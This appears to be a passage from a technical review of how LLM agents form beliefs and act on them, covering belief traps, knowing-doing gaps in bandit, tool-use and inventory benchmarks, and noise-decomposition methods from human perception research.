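*Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM Agents* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from the same group, describes how bad updating can make an agent's questions useless later in the same episode. It measures the agent's distance from the answer as Ψ = −log b(s*), where b(s*) is the probability the agent gives to the true state. Ψ is zero when the agent is certain of the truth and grows as that probability falls.

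The central assumption is that updating errors grow with Ψ. Above some threshold, the agent's update leaves Ψ higher than a Bayes filter starting from the same belief would, by at least mΨ − c, where m and c are constants. The benefit of an answer, however, has an upper limit. Suppose an answer can reduce Ψ by at most 0.5 and the updating error is 0.1Ψ. Once Ψ reaches 5, which means the agent gives the truth a probability of about 0.7%, the error cancels the whole benefit of the answer. From then on, the agent can't expect to make progress however many questions it asks. Zou and colleagues call this range of Ψ the belief-trap region.

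They tested the assumption on more than 150,000 updates by Qwen-2.5 models in a preference task, using the squared distance between the estimated and true preferences in place of Ψ. Even the smaller errors at each distance grew with distance, for both model sizes they show. The reference update was only an approximation, because it treated a yes-or-no answer as a measurement on a numerical scale. Compounding errors may also explain the decline in updating that Sobotka and colleagues measured, but the growing length of the record could explain it too.

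The trap also distorts training. If an agent asks an excellent early question but then gets lost and asks ten pointless ones, reinforcement learning can penalize the early question too. Zou and colleagues therefore end training episodes when progress appears to stall. In one task, Qwen-2.5-7B tests hidden circuits to work out which candidates they match. When episodes ended after three tests in a row that eliminated no candidates, accuracy rose from 61.67 to 77.83. Stopping at random with a probability of 10% at each step raised it to 69.00, so nearly half of the first gain may have come from shorter episodes alone.

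The stopping rules also serve as easy-to-compute diagnostic signals, but they can mislead. In a number-guessing game, the rule counts any guess that contradicts earlier feedback as a failure to track the remaining candidates. But a guess the player knows to be wrong is sometimes the best one in such games, because it divides the remaining possibilities most evenly.

### Diagnosing two parts that affect each other

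A low score for one part may therefore result from a failure in the other. The agent that listens at the hatch updates perfectly, but its C is zero because it never receives evidence that would raise the probability of the true state. Counting pointless questions can make poor updating look like poor information gathering, since an agent in a belief trap asks them because its beliefs are wrong. C can also be too high because it adds up rises and ignores falls, so a belief that swings repeatedly between 0.2 and 0.8 scores well.

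A better test replaces each part in turn and then both. These are the expected rewards for the two faulty agents described earlier, starting after one growl:

| Who gathers and who updates | Agent that overrates its hearing | Agent that ignores a second growl |
|---|---|---|
| Agent does both | −6.5 | −1 |
| Agent gathers, Bayes filter updates before the final decision | −1 | −1 |
| Bayesian agent gathers, agent updates | 3.72 | −2 |
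| Bayesian agent gathers, Bayes filter updates | 3.72 | 3.72 |

The first agent's original mistake was in updating, yet it performs perfectly once it is made to hear a second growl. The second agent gains nothing from better updating alone and loses 1 from better gathering alone, but gains 4.72 from both together. Testing either repair alone would therefore suggest that the part it fixes was already sound. As with repairs to belief and the action rule, how much of the gain is credited to each repair depends on which is made first.

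*From Prompts to Posteriors* covers every row except the third, which would require giving the model the evidence that the Bayesian agent collected. Another version would help find the cause of poor questions by supplying the correct belief before each choice of what to observe and leaving that choice to the agent. The agent that overrates its hearing would need both the correct belief of 0.85 and the true reliability of its hearing, and it would then listen for a second growl. If an agent still asks poor questions when it has the right belief and the right model of its observations, the fault is in how it chooses questions.

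## Diagnosing wrong actions taken on correct beliefs

An agent can gather good evidence, judge it correctly and still choose badly. In the tiger problem, an agent that has heard one growl, reports a probability of 0.85 that a door is safe and then opens it loses 5.5, all of it action loss. Researchers call this failure the knowing-doing gap. The name covers several different mistakes, which the agent's written reasoning can help to tell apart:

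| What the agent writes before it opens the door | The mistake |
|---|---|
| The door is probably safe | It never compares the two actions |
| Opening is worth 10 × 0.85 = 8.5 | It leaves out the penalty |
| Opening is worth −6.5 and listening −1, so opening is better | It misreads its own figures |
| Listening is better | It acts against its own conclusion |

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the gap as a failure to carry out an algorithm that the model can write correctly, and recommends running the algorithm in an external interpreter. A program would prevent slips in arithmetic and misread figures, but it can't help an agent that never sets up the comparison or ignores the answer.

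### Greedy choices in bandit problems

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, measured the gap with multi-armed bandits. In these problems an agent repeatedly presses one of several buttons, each of which pays a random reward around an unknown average. It has to balance pressing the best button so far against trying the others. A standard method, the upper confidence bound or UCB rule, gives each button the value

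average reward so far + √(2 ln t ÷ n)

where t is the number of steps and n is the number of times the agent has pressed that button. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty, and it is infinite for an untried button. The rule picks the button with the highest value.

The researchers asked Gemma2 27B to write out the UCB rule, calculate the values and act on them, for 50 steps in each of 64 bandits. They counted its reasoning as correct if the same button ranked first by the model's values and by the correctly calculated values. They classed an action as optimal if it chose that button, greedy if it chose the best of the buttons already tried, and "other" if it did neither. The model's reasoning was correct 87% of the time, but after correct reasoning it took the optimal action in only 21% of cases and the greedy one in 58% (the paper's introduction gives 64%).

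Under these definitions, once an agent has tried every button, choosing the best tried button counts as optimal. Every greedy action therefore occurred while at least one button was untried, when correct reasoning requires little more than knowing that untried buttons have infinite value. The 58% shows that the model tended not to try new buttons, not that it generally fails to act on its calculations. In the paper's sample response, Gemma2 gives the untried buttons infinite value and then writes that green, at 1.47, has the highest value. Its action followed from this misreading of its own figures.

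Another experiment supports this interpretation. When the researchers made the models try every button at the start, Gemma2 27B almost matched the UCB rule. Without this requirement, it tried about 65% of the buttons when there were ten and 45% when there were twenty.

The UCB rule is also an imperfect reference over so few steps. With 20 buttons, it uses 40% of a 50-step episode to try each one once, and the 9B and 27B models lost less reward than the rule did. A model that departs from the rule is disobeying its instructions, but it doesn't necessarily lose reward by doing so.

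The smallest model, Gemma2 2B, instead tended to choose the most frequent action in its history, even when another action had a better record. When the researchers took short histories of random choices and repeated the last action up to 100 times, Gemma2 2B did this 96% of the time, compared with 14% for the 27B model.

Schmied and colleagues then trained the 2B and 9B models with reinforcement learning on their own written reasoning, and regret fell for both. In the 2B model, the share of buttons tried rose by 12 percentage points, and when the history contained at most ten repetitions, the share of choices that copied the most frequent action fell from 70% to 35%. An extra reward for pressing an untried button raised the share of buttons tried from 50% to 70%. The researchers conclude that training narrows the knowing-doing gap, but they report the gap only for the 27B model before training.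 The smaller models may have improved because they reasoned better, followed their reasoning more closely, or both.

### When training makes agents greedier

Lower regret doesn't always mean that an agent explores better. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Greedy Wins*, trained Qwen 2.5 7B on bandits with five buttons and tested it over 300 steps, six times the length of its training episodes. The last column shows how often a policy never pressed the best button again after step 150:

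| Policy | Average reward | Greedy choices | Best button abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen before training | 0.79 | 65.4% | 0% |
| Qwen trained on the bandit's rewards | 1.01 | 91.7% | 4.7% |
| Qwen rewarded for matching the UCB rule | 1.05 | 97.0% | 9.4% |
| UCB rule | 1.04 | 95.4% | 4.7% |
| Always greedy | 1.01 | 98.3% | 25.0% |

With 64 test runs per policy, 9.4% is six runs and 4.7% is three, so the difference between the UCB rule and its imitator could be chance. The change in the imitator's reasoning is clearer. Early in training it wrote the correct formula and miscalculated. By the end, 98% of its explanations used a different one:

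average reward so far + C × √(ln(n + 1) ÷ n)

Chen and colleagues use a version of the UCB rule in which a button's bonus is C × √(ln t ÷ n), where t is the step and n is the number of times the agent has pressed that button. If C is 0.5 and the agent has pressed a button once, the bonus grows from 0.76 at step 10 to 1.19 at step 300, so the agent eventually tries the button again. The new formula keeps the bonus at 0.42 however long the agent waits, so one unlucky result can rule out a good button permanently. The model's choices fitted this formula better than the original. Its knowing-doing gap had shrunk partly because its reasoning had become greedier, so a smaller gap is not always an improvement.

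### Calling a tool when it is needed

Calling a tool is a yes-or-no decision that researchers can compare with a belief. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested whether models use a calculator or a search tool when they need one. Since need depends on the model, each model first answered every question ten times without tools, and the researchers counted a tool as necessary if the model failed at least once. Four Qwen3 and Llama 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters then made the wrong choice on 26.5% to 54.0% of arithmetic problems and 30.8% to 41.8% of factual questions. On arithmetic, Qwen3-8B mostly called the calculator when it didn't need to, while Llama-3.2-3B mostly failed to call it when it did.

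To locate the fault, the researchers trained a linear probe to predict from a model's activations whether the model needed the tool. The probe was right in most cases where the model chose wrongly, so they attribute those errors to the step from belief to action. When they forced or blocked tool calls according to the probe's output, Qwen3-8B's rate of wrong choices on held-out arithmetic problems fell from 41.6% to 9.4%.

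However, the researchers trained the probe on outside labels, so its success doesn't show that the model had formed the belief. When Cheng and colleagues asked the models whether they needed a calculator, the answers correlated only weakly with the actual need (0.07 to 0.23), but Qwen3-8B then acted against its own answer in just 2% of cases. Its errors therefore looked like the result of wrong beliefs, whereas the probe results had made them look like failures to act on correct ones. Asking also changed whether Qwen3-8B called the calculator in 49% of cases, so its stated beliefs may not be the ones behind its usual choices.

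The paper also reports that the probe for need and a second probe for the model's action point in almost unrelated directions in the last layers, including in Llama-3.1-70B. It presents this as the reason the model doesn't act on its belief. But probes trained on two labels that often disagree tend to point in different directions anyway, so the angle may only reflect that disagreement without explaining it.

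Some mismatches also do little harm. A model that answers correctly nine times in ten "needs" a tool by this definition, yet it gets only one answer in ten wrong when it answers directly. An unnecessary call to a calculator takes only a little time. The definition also depends on the number of trials. Increasing the trials from 5 to 15 raised the share of arithmetic problems classed as needing a tool from 26% to 35%.

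Okcu and colleagues tried to find when a decision goes wrong. They interrupted gpt-oss-20b at many points as it reasoned about its next move in a grid world, made it choose a move, and asked it six questions about its current state. Its preferred move changed from an optimal move to a worse one 161 times. In 66 of these, all six answers remained correct, so the model hadn't lost track of those facts, though it may have been wrong about something the questions didn't cover.

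### STOCKTAKE, a complete diagnosis

Once a model knows that it needs a calculator, the right action is obvious, but Deb and Krishnan designed STOCKTAKE, published in July 2026, so that choosing the right action would be difficult in itself. A language model manages orders for an electronics importer for 26 weeks and tries to keep the total cost low. Six hidden factors can change each week: customer demand, the main supplier's reliability, freight prices, port congestion, product quality and the state of the Suez Canal. Each moves at random between normal conditions and one or more kinds of trouble. For example, a clear port has a 6% chance each week of developing a backlog, and a backlog has a 30% chance each week of becoming serious congestion.

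The model sees only symptoms, such as how many days ships wait for a berth. Some symptoms are misleading by design. The supplier's scorecard always looks one level better than the truth, and a false alarm at the canal reduces traffic as much as the first week of a real closure.

Every week the model orders up to 100 units and writes down its reasons. Sea freight normally costs $4 a unit and takes three weeks, while air freight costs $15 and takes one. Storage costs $1 per unit per week, and every missed sale costs $20. The model can also fix the freight price in advance, pay for an inspection of a batch, or buy a report on the canal or the supplier.

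The reference policy runs an exact Bayes filter for each factor. This is feasible because the factors evolve independently and the orders don't affect them. It then chooses the cheapest action by sampling possible futures from these beliefs, a method called a rollout. The floor policy ignores the symptoms. Each week it orders enough to bring its stock, including units on the way, up to

20 × 4 + 1.67 × 4 × √4 ≈ 93 units

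The first term covers average demand of 20 units a week for four weeks, which is the shipping time plus the week between orders. The second is a safety margin based on a standard deviation of 4 units a week.

The skill score places each run between these two policies:

skill = (floor's cost − agent's cost) ÷ (floor's cost − reference's cost)

With the hidden events of seed 1, the floor spent $9,101, the reference averaged $6,932 over 20 runs, and Claude Sonnet 5 spent $8,539. Its skill was therefore

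(9,101 − 8,539) ÷ (9,101 − 6,932) = 562 ÷ 2,169 = 0.26

It made about a quarter of the saving that the reference made, and spent $1,607 more than the reference.

To measure beliefs, Deb and Krishnan had GPT-5 mini read the model's weekly reasons and list the factors it described as current problems. They counted a period of trouble as detected if the model named the factor at any time after the trouble began. Each model ran once on each of 50 seeds:

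| Model | Trouble detected | Average delay (weeks) | Average skill | Median skill | Runs cheaper than the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 42 of 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 40 of 50 |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | 0.32 | −0.13 | −0.08 | 21 of 50 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | 0.32 | −0.23 | 0.15 | 28 of 50 |

All four models detected 84% to 88% of the trouble, usually in the week it began, but their average skill ranged from 0.62 to −0.23. The two with the lowest skill were slightly quicker to name problems than the other two. Deb and Krishnan conclude that the models fail mainly at choosing actions (control) rather than at estimating the hidden state.

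### Doing too little and doing too much

On seed 1, Claude Sonnet 5 responded too little. It identified the port congestion in week 16 and skipped that week's sea order. By week 22 it had no stock, but it ordered nothing because 104 units were already on their way, even though the congestion was delaying them. It was out of stock for four straight weeks, which cost $660 to $823 a week. The reference kept placing modest orders, which arrived once the port cleared.

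DeepSeek-V4-Pro overreacted on seed 25 when the canal closed in week 4. It locked in the freight price for four weeks, paid for air freight and ordered 80 more units, although it already had 117 on the way and was selling about 20 a week. The canal reopened after two weeks, and the run ended with a skill of −1.45.

One model can make both mistakes. In all nine runs where Claude Sonnet 5 did worse than the floor, it spent more on air freight than the difference between its cost and the floor's. GPT-5.4 tended to do too little. It never locked in the freight price in 87% of the runs with a price spike, and never paid for an inspection in 63% of the runs with quality failures, though it mentioned these problems in its written reasons.

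Deb and Krishnan count these omissions as under-response, but ignoring a known problem is a mistake only if the remedy is worth its price. At most 6% of units are defective, or 1.2 units in a batch of 20. An inspection recovers about 70% of these, or 0.84 units. Each recovered unit saves at most $35, with $15 for rework and $20 if it prevents a missed sale, so the inspection saves at most about $29 but costs $40. Even with these maximum savings, inspecting would pay only for batches of more than 27 units. Some of GPT-5.4's omissions may therefore have been good decisions.

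### Is control really the bottleneck?

The belief measure in STOCKTAKE records whether a model names a problem, but good decisions also depend on how serious the problem is and how long it will last. Consider a unit of air freight. Let q be the probability that it prevents a missed sale. If it doesn't, the unit can at least replace a later one sent by sea, saving $4. Ignoring storage costs, air freight is worth buying if

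20q + 4(1 − q) > 15

which means q > 0.69. "The port is congested" doesn't tell the model whether q is 0.5 or 0.9. Claude Sonnet 5's mistake on seed 1 was partly of this kind. It named the right problem but expected its 104 units to arrive over weeks 23 to 25, when the trapped orders in fact landed together in week 25. That is an error of belief, and a list of named factors can't reveal it.

The measure is also lenient. It doesn't count false alarms, so a model that described all six factors as problems every week would detect every problem immediately, but it might also buy protection it didn't need. False alarms probably don't explain Claude Sonnet 5's overspending, because about nine in ten of its air orders in its nine worst runs coincided with real trouble. Deb and Krishnan give no such figure for Grok 4.5 or DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose low scores they attribute to over-response. In a week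 with several problems, naming one is enough for a correct diagnosis. Even so, the models correctly diagnosed only 69% to 80% of the weeks with trouble, a lower rate than for whole periods.

The reference also has the advantage of using the true probabilities. When the canal is on watch, there is a 50% chance that it closes the next week and a 20% chance of a false alarm. After a sharp fall in traffic, the filter therefore gives a real closure a probability of 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.2) = 0.71. The models get only the statement that trouble may or may not turn into a real disruption, so part of their shortfall comes from the description. This alone can't explain scores below zero, since the floor doesn't use these probabilities either.

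Deb and Krishnan also report a "knowing-doing rate", the share of correctly diagnosed weeks in which the model still ran out of stock. On seeds with long port congestion, it was 34% to 43%. But the models ran out of stock more often in the weeks they diagnosed correctly than in the weeks they missed. For Claude Sonnet 5, the rates were 34% and 19%. Diagnosis probably didn't cause the shortages, because severe problems are both easier to notice and harder to withstand, as Deb and Krishnan point out. A shortage may also result from an order placed weeks earlier. The rate would be a better measure of poor choices if they subtracted how often the reference ran out of stock in the same weeks.

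Chance affects individual results more than the overall comparison. Each model had only one run per seed, so a skill of 0.26 on seed 1 could have been quite different on a second attempt. A difference of 0.85 in average skill over 49 seeds (the researchers excluded one where the floor beat the reference) is much harder to attribute to luck. But the averages exaggerate some failures, because the floor and the reference cost nearly the same on some seeds. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has the lowest average, but its median is above zero and it beat the floor in more than half its runs.

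STOCKTAKE therefore gives good evidence that failing to notice problems doesn't explain the differences between these models. It doesn't establish that they estimate the hidden state well enough to act on it. Three further experiments would help:

- Give each model the filter's probabilities every week. If its costs barely fall, poor estimates are probably not its main problem, provided it uses the probabilities.
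- Give the rollout policy only the problems that the model named. If costs stay close to the reference's, naming the problems was enough to act well.
- Run each model on a seed with no trouble at all. A model that does worse than the floor there has difficulty with ordinary stock control, whatever it believes about hidden problems.

### Ability that goes unused

An agent that chooses badly on a correct belief may be unable to work out the right action, or it may be able to and not do so. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate these cases by comparing a model with its own ability instead of an optimal policy. They define goal-directedness as the tendency to use available resources and abilities to achieve a given goal, and measure it as

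(actual result − random result) ÷ (result predicted from ability − random result)

In one task, a model is given up to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high, and has to build the tallest possible tower from two of them. It can measure a block any number of times, but each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. For a 10 cm block, one reading is typically off by about 1 cm, and the average of four readings by about 0.5 cm.

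To measure ability, the researchers ask the model to estimate the height of a single block and record its errors. They then simulate an agent that makes errors of the same size on every block and picks the two that seem tallest. With five blocks, two random ones have an average total height of 15 cm and the tallest two 17.5 cm. Suppose the simulated agent averages 17.2 cm and the model 16.3 cm. The model's goal-directedness is then

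(16.3 − 15) ÷ (17.2 − 15) = 0.59

The model's tower is 1.2 cm shorter than the tallest tower. Limited ability accounts for 0.3 cm of the gap, and the other 0.9 cm comes from ability the model didn't use. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it builds as well as its measurements allow.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in March and April 2025, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o. Most fell short of their own ability when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the only task, and the longer record didn't explain the drop in performance. In a related task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and got 10.17 and 10.29 cm for two of them, a difference far smaller than the likely error. It wrote that it should probably take multiple measurements, but acted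 against that conclusion and went ahead without them.

In another task, the models had to plan two towers of similar height and build them despite random disruptions. GPT-4o built almost perfectly when the researchers told it exactly what to build, but did no better than the other models on the full task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash made about as many mistakes on the full task as their results on the separate parts predicted. Better motivation might help GPT-4o, while the other two would need better skills.

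This interpretation assumes that a model can work out how the parts fit together. If it can't, its low score reflects poor planning rather than unused ability. The researchers checked the records and found that the models nearly always had the right approach, though on some tasks they needed an extra hint that the first plan might not be the best.

A researcher could apply the same method to STOCKTAKE by telling Claude Sonnet 5 how many weeks the port will stay blocked and how many units are waiting outside it, then asking only for the best order. If it answers well, it had the ability to avoid the shortage on seed 1 and didn't use it; otherwise, correct beliefs wouldn't have been enough to avoid the shortage.

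Everitt and colleagues also tried telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it". Its towers improved but still fell well short of what they expected from its ability. This may be because developers train models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, so a model may limit its measurements even though the task doesn't ask it to. It would then be giving up some height to save effort, and its choices could be consistent with what it values even though they look like mistakes to a researcher who scores only the tower.

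## Inferring the source of error from choices alone

Sometimes researchers have only a record of what an agent observed and chose, and can't ask it what it believes, read its activations or replace its parts. Scientists who study human perception usually work from this kind of record. They write a Bayesian model of the task, add random errors at different stages, and see which version best predicts people's mistakes.

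### Where noise enters and what trace it leaves

Suppose an agent in the tiger problem hears n growls. A Bayes filter changes the log-odds that the tiger is on the left by +1.73 for each growl on the left and −1.73 for each growl on the right. Write ℓₜ for the correct change after growl t. A noisy agent instead ends up with

log-odds = Σₜ (ℓₜ + εₜ) + δ

where εₜ is a new random error at each update and δ is a single random error when the agent chooses. If each ε has variance U and δ has variance C, and the errors are independent, the total variance of the noise is

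n × U + C

Updating noise therefore grows with the number of growls, while choice noise stays the same. A researcher can tell them apart by comparing choices after histories of different lengths that support the same belief. Two growls on the left give a probability of 0.970 that the tiger is there, and so do five on the left and three on the right. With one step remaining, the agent should open the right-hand door in both cases. An agent with only choice noise (C = 1) fails to open it 10% of the time after either history. An agent with only updating noise (U = 0.5) fails 10% of the time after two growls and 26% after eight.

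Noise in sensing, such as mishearing which side a growl came from, also accumulates. The researcher can measure it separately by playing one growl and asking where it came from.

Other faults can leave the same traces. If a longer record distracts the agent when it chooses, choice noise grows with the record's length and looks like updating noise. A random error in the starting belief looks like choice noise because it enters only once.

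### People judging a sequence of cards

Drugowitsch, Wyart and colleagues (2016), in *Computational Precision of Mental Inference as Critical Source of Human Choice Suboptimality*, used this method to find out why people make poor decisions from ambiguous evidence. Participants saw a sequence of 2 to 16 tilted patterns, called cards, at about three per second, then chose which of two or three decks the cards had come from. In the two-deck version, the decks' tilts centred on +45° and −45° but overlapped heavily. A card tilted by θ changed the log-odds by sin 2θ, so even the clearest card multiplied the odds by only 2.7, compared with 5.7 for a growl.

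People chose less accurately than an ideal observer, and the variability of their choices around the ideal ones grew almost in proportion to the number of cards. Choice noise alone can't explain that growth. To test whether poor eyesight could explain it, the researchers ran a second experiment in which a tone sometimes signalled that participants should judge only the last card. Participants could distinguish tilts about 2.4° apart, but eyesight alone would explain their mistakes on whole sequences only if that threshold were about 21°.

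When the researchers fitted all three kinds of noise together, updating noise accounted for 89% of the variability in the first experiment and 96% in the second. These percentages are shares of variance, not of lost reward. In a simulation of the first experiment, sensing noise alone made 2% of choices differ from the ideal ones, updating noise alone 13%, and choice noise alone 3%. Updating is still the largest source by this measure, but by a smaller margin, because the error rate grows more slowly than the variance. Noise also changes choices most often when the evidence is nearly balanced, which is when mistakes lose the least reward.

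In *Efficient stabilization of imprecise statistical inference through conditional belief updating*, Drevet, Drugowitsch and Wyart gave their ideal observer the same kind of sensory errors that people make. It still chose correctly 87% of the time, compared with 77% for the participants.

### Random errors and wrong calculations

A fixed but wrong rule can produce mistakes that look random to a researcher who doesn't know the rule. Suppose an agent in the tiger problem remembers only the last two growls and opens a door only if they agree. When there have been two more growls on the left than on the right, it should always open the right-hand door. It does so every time after two growls, but in only half of the possible orders of four growls and 40% of the orders of six. To a researcher who recorded only the number of growls on each side, the agent's choices would seem more random after more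 growls, just as they would with updating noise.

Sanborn, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Noise in Cognition*, a review of research on variable behaviour, describe how repeating a trial answers this objection. The agent with the fixed rule makes the same choice whenever it hears the same growls in the same order, but an agent with random noise may not. Drugowitsch and colleagues did this in a third experiment, without telling participants that sequences would recur. They divided the error in each update into a part that depends only on the cards, with variance B, and a random part with variance V. The errors on two presentations of the same sequence then have a correlation of

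B ÷ (B + V)

Systematic error made up 33% of the total with two decks and 37% with three. Part of it came from giving recent cards too much weight. The researchers confirmed this by shuffling the order of a repeated sequence, which made people's choices less consistent. The rest was random, and with two decks people lost about 29% of the information in each card to it. This method detects systematic errors without identifying them, but only if they stay the same between presentations. A bias that drifted over the session would look random, though the researchers checked for drift and found no sign of it.

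Trials are easier to repeat with a software agent because a researcher can restore the same history many times and the agent won't remember earlier attempts. If a language model always selects its most probable output and gives the same answer each time, its errors on that history aren't random, even if they look erratic across different histories.

### Comparing every combination of faults

Another reply to the objection is to write down the possible wrong rules and test them. In factorial model comparison, researchers list possible faults at each stage and fit a model for every combination. In a simple version, the decision rule is either Bayesian or a rule of thumb, and the agent carries it out with or without noise.

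Stengård and van den Berg (2019), in *Imperfect Bayesian inference in visual perception*, fitted 14 models of this kind to a search task. Thirty people looked at four tilted ellipses and reported whether one of them was a target. The ellipses appeared for 67 milliseconds or stayed until the person answered. With brief viewing, a Bayesian rule with noise in its calculations fitted much better than any other model. With unlimited viewing, it was nearly tied with a noisy version of a cruder rule, under which a person reports a target whenever the largest tilt exceeds some threshold. All the ellipses were equally clear in that condition, so the two rules predict almost the same choices. In the brief displays, some ellipses were clearer than others, and only the Bayesian rule gives the clearer ones more weight.

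Stengård and van den Berg divided up the loss by comparing each person's sensitivity with that of two ideal observers, one with the person's sensory noise and one with none. If a person reached 80% of the first observer's sensitivity and 70% of the second's, faulty calculation would account for 20 of the 30 points lost, or two thirds. By this measure, faulty calculation accounted for 92.6% of the loss under unlimited viewing and 27.0% under brief viewing. They round the second figure to about a third in their discussion.

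The share fell because the loss from poor vision rose, not because people calculated better when they were rushed. Compared with an ideal observer with the same eyesight, they lost 19% of their sensitivity under brief viewing and 12% to 17% under unlimited viewing, depending on how much sensory noise the researchers assumed. A fault's percentage share can change a great deal while the fault itself stays about the same size.

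The results also depended on assumptions about inattention. In the main analysis, which limited the rate of random guessing in the Bayesian models, the overall loss was 18.1%. Without limits on the models' parameters, the estimated rate of guessing rose from 3.7% to 13.7%, and the loss fell to 11.7%.

Stengård and van den Berg couldn't identify what was wrong with the calculations. They simulated four faults, including noise in judging each ellipse and an exaggerated belief about how much the tilts vary. All four produced errors with nearly the same bell-shaped distribution, so their "imperfect Bayesian" model covers both random errors and wrong beliefs about the task. Repeated trials, as in the card experiment, would have separated the two.

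*Suboptimal human inference can invert the bias-variance trade-off* (Eissa, Gold and colleagues, 2022) used a task closer to the tiger problem. People saw 2, 5 or 10 balls and decided which of two jars they came from. In the hardest unequal version, 20% of the balls in one jar were of the rare colour, compared with 10% in the other. A rare ball doubles the odds for the first jar, and it takes nearly six common balls to cancel it. The main model adds noise at each update and lets the weight of a rare ball differ from its correct value.

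Bayesian models best described 55% of the 198 people in this version, and simpler rules, such as choosing the first jar after seeing any rare ball, best described the rest. In an easier version, Bayesian models best described 86%. But the data often failed to distinguish one Bayesian model from another. Among people assigned to a Bayesian model, the evidence for that model was strong in only about a third to two fifths of cases. Each person made only 42 choices in each version, so the results are more reliable for the group than for any one person.

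Acerbi, Vijayakumar and Wolpert (2014), in *On the Origins of Suboptimality in Human Probabilistic Inference*, combined factorial comparison with a control for memory. They displayed the starting probabilities on screen as 100 dots, one of which was the target, and gave people a noisy cue to its position. People came about as close to optimal when the dots formed two clusters as when they formed one. In earlier experiments, where people had to learn the probabilities over many trials, they had struggled with two clusters, so the difficulty was probably in learning or remembering the probabilities. The best model included noise in the final belief, but the researchers note that this could also represent noise in choosing an action. Each trial had only one cue, so they couldn't distinguish the two by checking how noise grew with evidence.

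### Finding the world in which the behaviour makes sense

A systematic error may come from a wrong model of the world, and researchers can estimate that model from choices too. Weiss, Chambon and colleagues (2021), in *Interacting with volatile environments stabilizes hidden-state inference and its brain signatures*, asked 24 people to track a hidden state that switched between two values with an average probability of 0.125 per trial. If someone thinks this probability is h, their belief b becomes

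(1 − h) b + h (1 − b)

before the next evidence arrives. The researchers estimated both h and the amount of updating noise. When people only watched cards and named the deck, they behaved as if h were 0.191. When their own key presses determined which deck the cards came from, they behaved as if it were 0.115. A belief of 0.95 would fall to 0.78 before the next trial in the first case and to 0.85 in the second. The noise was about the same in both.

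Weiss and colleagues used these estimates to predict that people would do better in the key-press version when switches are rare and in the watching version when switches are common. Both predictions held, although average accuracy was 82% in both versions. Successful predictions like these are stronger evidence than a good fit to the original choices.

Inverse rational control extends the idea to whole POMDPs. *Inverse Rational Control* (2018) treats an animal as acting optimally under assumptions about the world that may be wrong, and estimates those assumptions along with its rewards. *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2019) puts the assumptions and rewards into a list of parameters θ. The researcher sees the true states and the agent's actions, but not its beliefs. The method has three steps:

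1. Find the optimal policy for each possible θ.
2. Work out how likely the recorded actions would be under each policy.
3. Choose the θ that makes those actions most likely, and use it to reconstruct the agent's beliefs over time.

For example, suppose an agent in the tiger problem without a fixed end opens a door only after hearing five more growls from one side than the other. Kaelbling and colleagues found that a lead of two is enough when the agent hears the tiger on the correct side 85% of the time, and that a lead of five is right when this accuracy is 65%. A researcher using inverse rational control could therefore infer that the agent underestimates its accuracy. But the agent might instead know its accuracy and regard meeting the tiger as much worse than the −100 the problem assigns.

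The 2020 version of *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* tested the method on a simulated agent and recovered its true parameters. This check is necessary, but the simulated agent was designed to act optimally for some θ, and a real agent may not be optimal for any θ. If an agent has correct beliefs and ordinary preferences but makes the same arithmetic slip every time, the method will look for a false belief or an unusual preference that makes the slip sensible. In the terms used earlier, it tends to misclassify action loss as belief loss or as a difference in aims.

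In *Optimal inference with suboptimal models*, a paper on addiction, Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2015) argue that harmful behaviour can follow from sound inference based on unusual prior beliefs. They say researchers should therefore study those beliefs instead of assuming that the inference is faulty.

### Different beliefs and values, identical choices

More data can't always settle whether an agent has unusual beliefs or unusual values. An agent with belief b and utilities u chooses the action with the highest total

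Σₛ b(s) u(s, a)

Suppose we choose any positive number w(s) for each state s, multiply the state's probability by w(s), rescale the probabilities to add up to 1, and divide all the utilities in that state by w(s). The expected utility of every action changes by the same factor, so the agent makes exactly the same choices with a different belief and different utilities. *What is value* uses a related exchange to rewrite decision problems, replacing the costs of outcomes with prior beliefs about them.

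In the last step of the tiger problem, let L be the loss the agent attaches to meeting the tiger. As in the revealed-belief method, opening a door is best if L is below 1 + 11p ÷ (1 − p), where p is the agent's belief that the door is safe. These pairs of belief and loss therefore all explain a decision to open it:

| Belief that the door is safe | Losses for which opening is best |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | Below 45 |
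| 0.85 | Below about 63 |
| 0.90 | Below 100 |
| 0.95 | Below 210 |

An agent that opens a door after one growl may have a belief above 0.90 and treat the penalty as 100, or it may have the correct belief of 0.85 and treat the penalty as less than about 63. The first agent has a belief loss of 5.5. The second has an action loss of 5.5 if the researcher scores it by the stated penalty, but it has no regret by its own values.

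The card experiments can't detect another error of this kind. Because correct answers count the same for every deck, the best choice is the most probable deck. A person who doubles the weight of every card makes the same choices as before if the noise doubles too. Drugowitsch and colleagues therefore had to fix the weight of the evidence at its true value to estimate the size of the noise. That assumption doesn't affect their conclusion about where the noise enters, which depends on how the noise grows with the number of cards.

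### Experiments that separate belief from utility

Varying the stated penalty alone, as in the revealed-belief method, isn't enough if the agent may give penalties the wrong weight. It also helps to vary the evidence. Suppose an agent multiplies the weight of each growl by β and the extra loss from meeting the tiger, L − 1, by c. The penalty L* at which it stops opening the door then satisfies

ln(L* − 1) = ln 11 + 1.73 × β × lead − ln c

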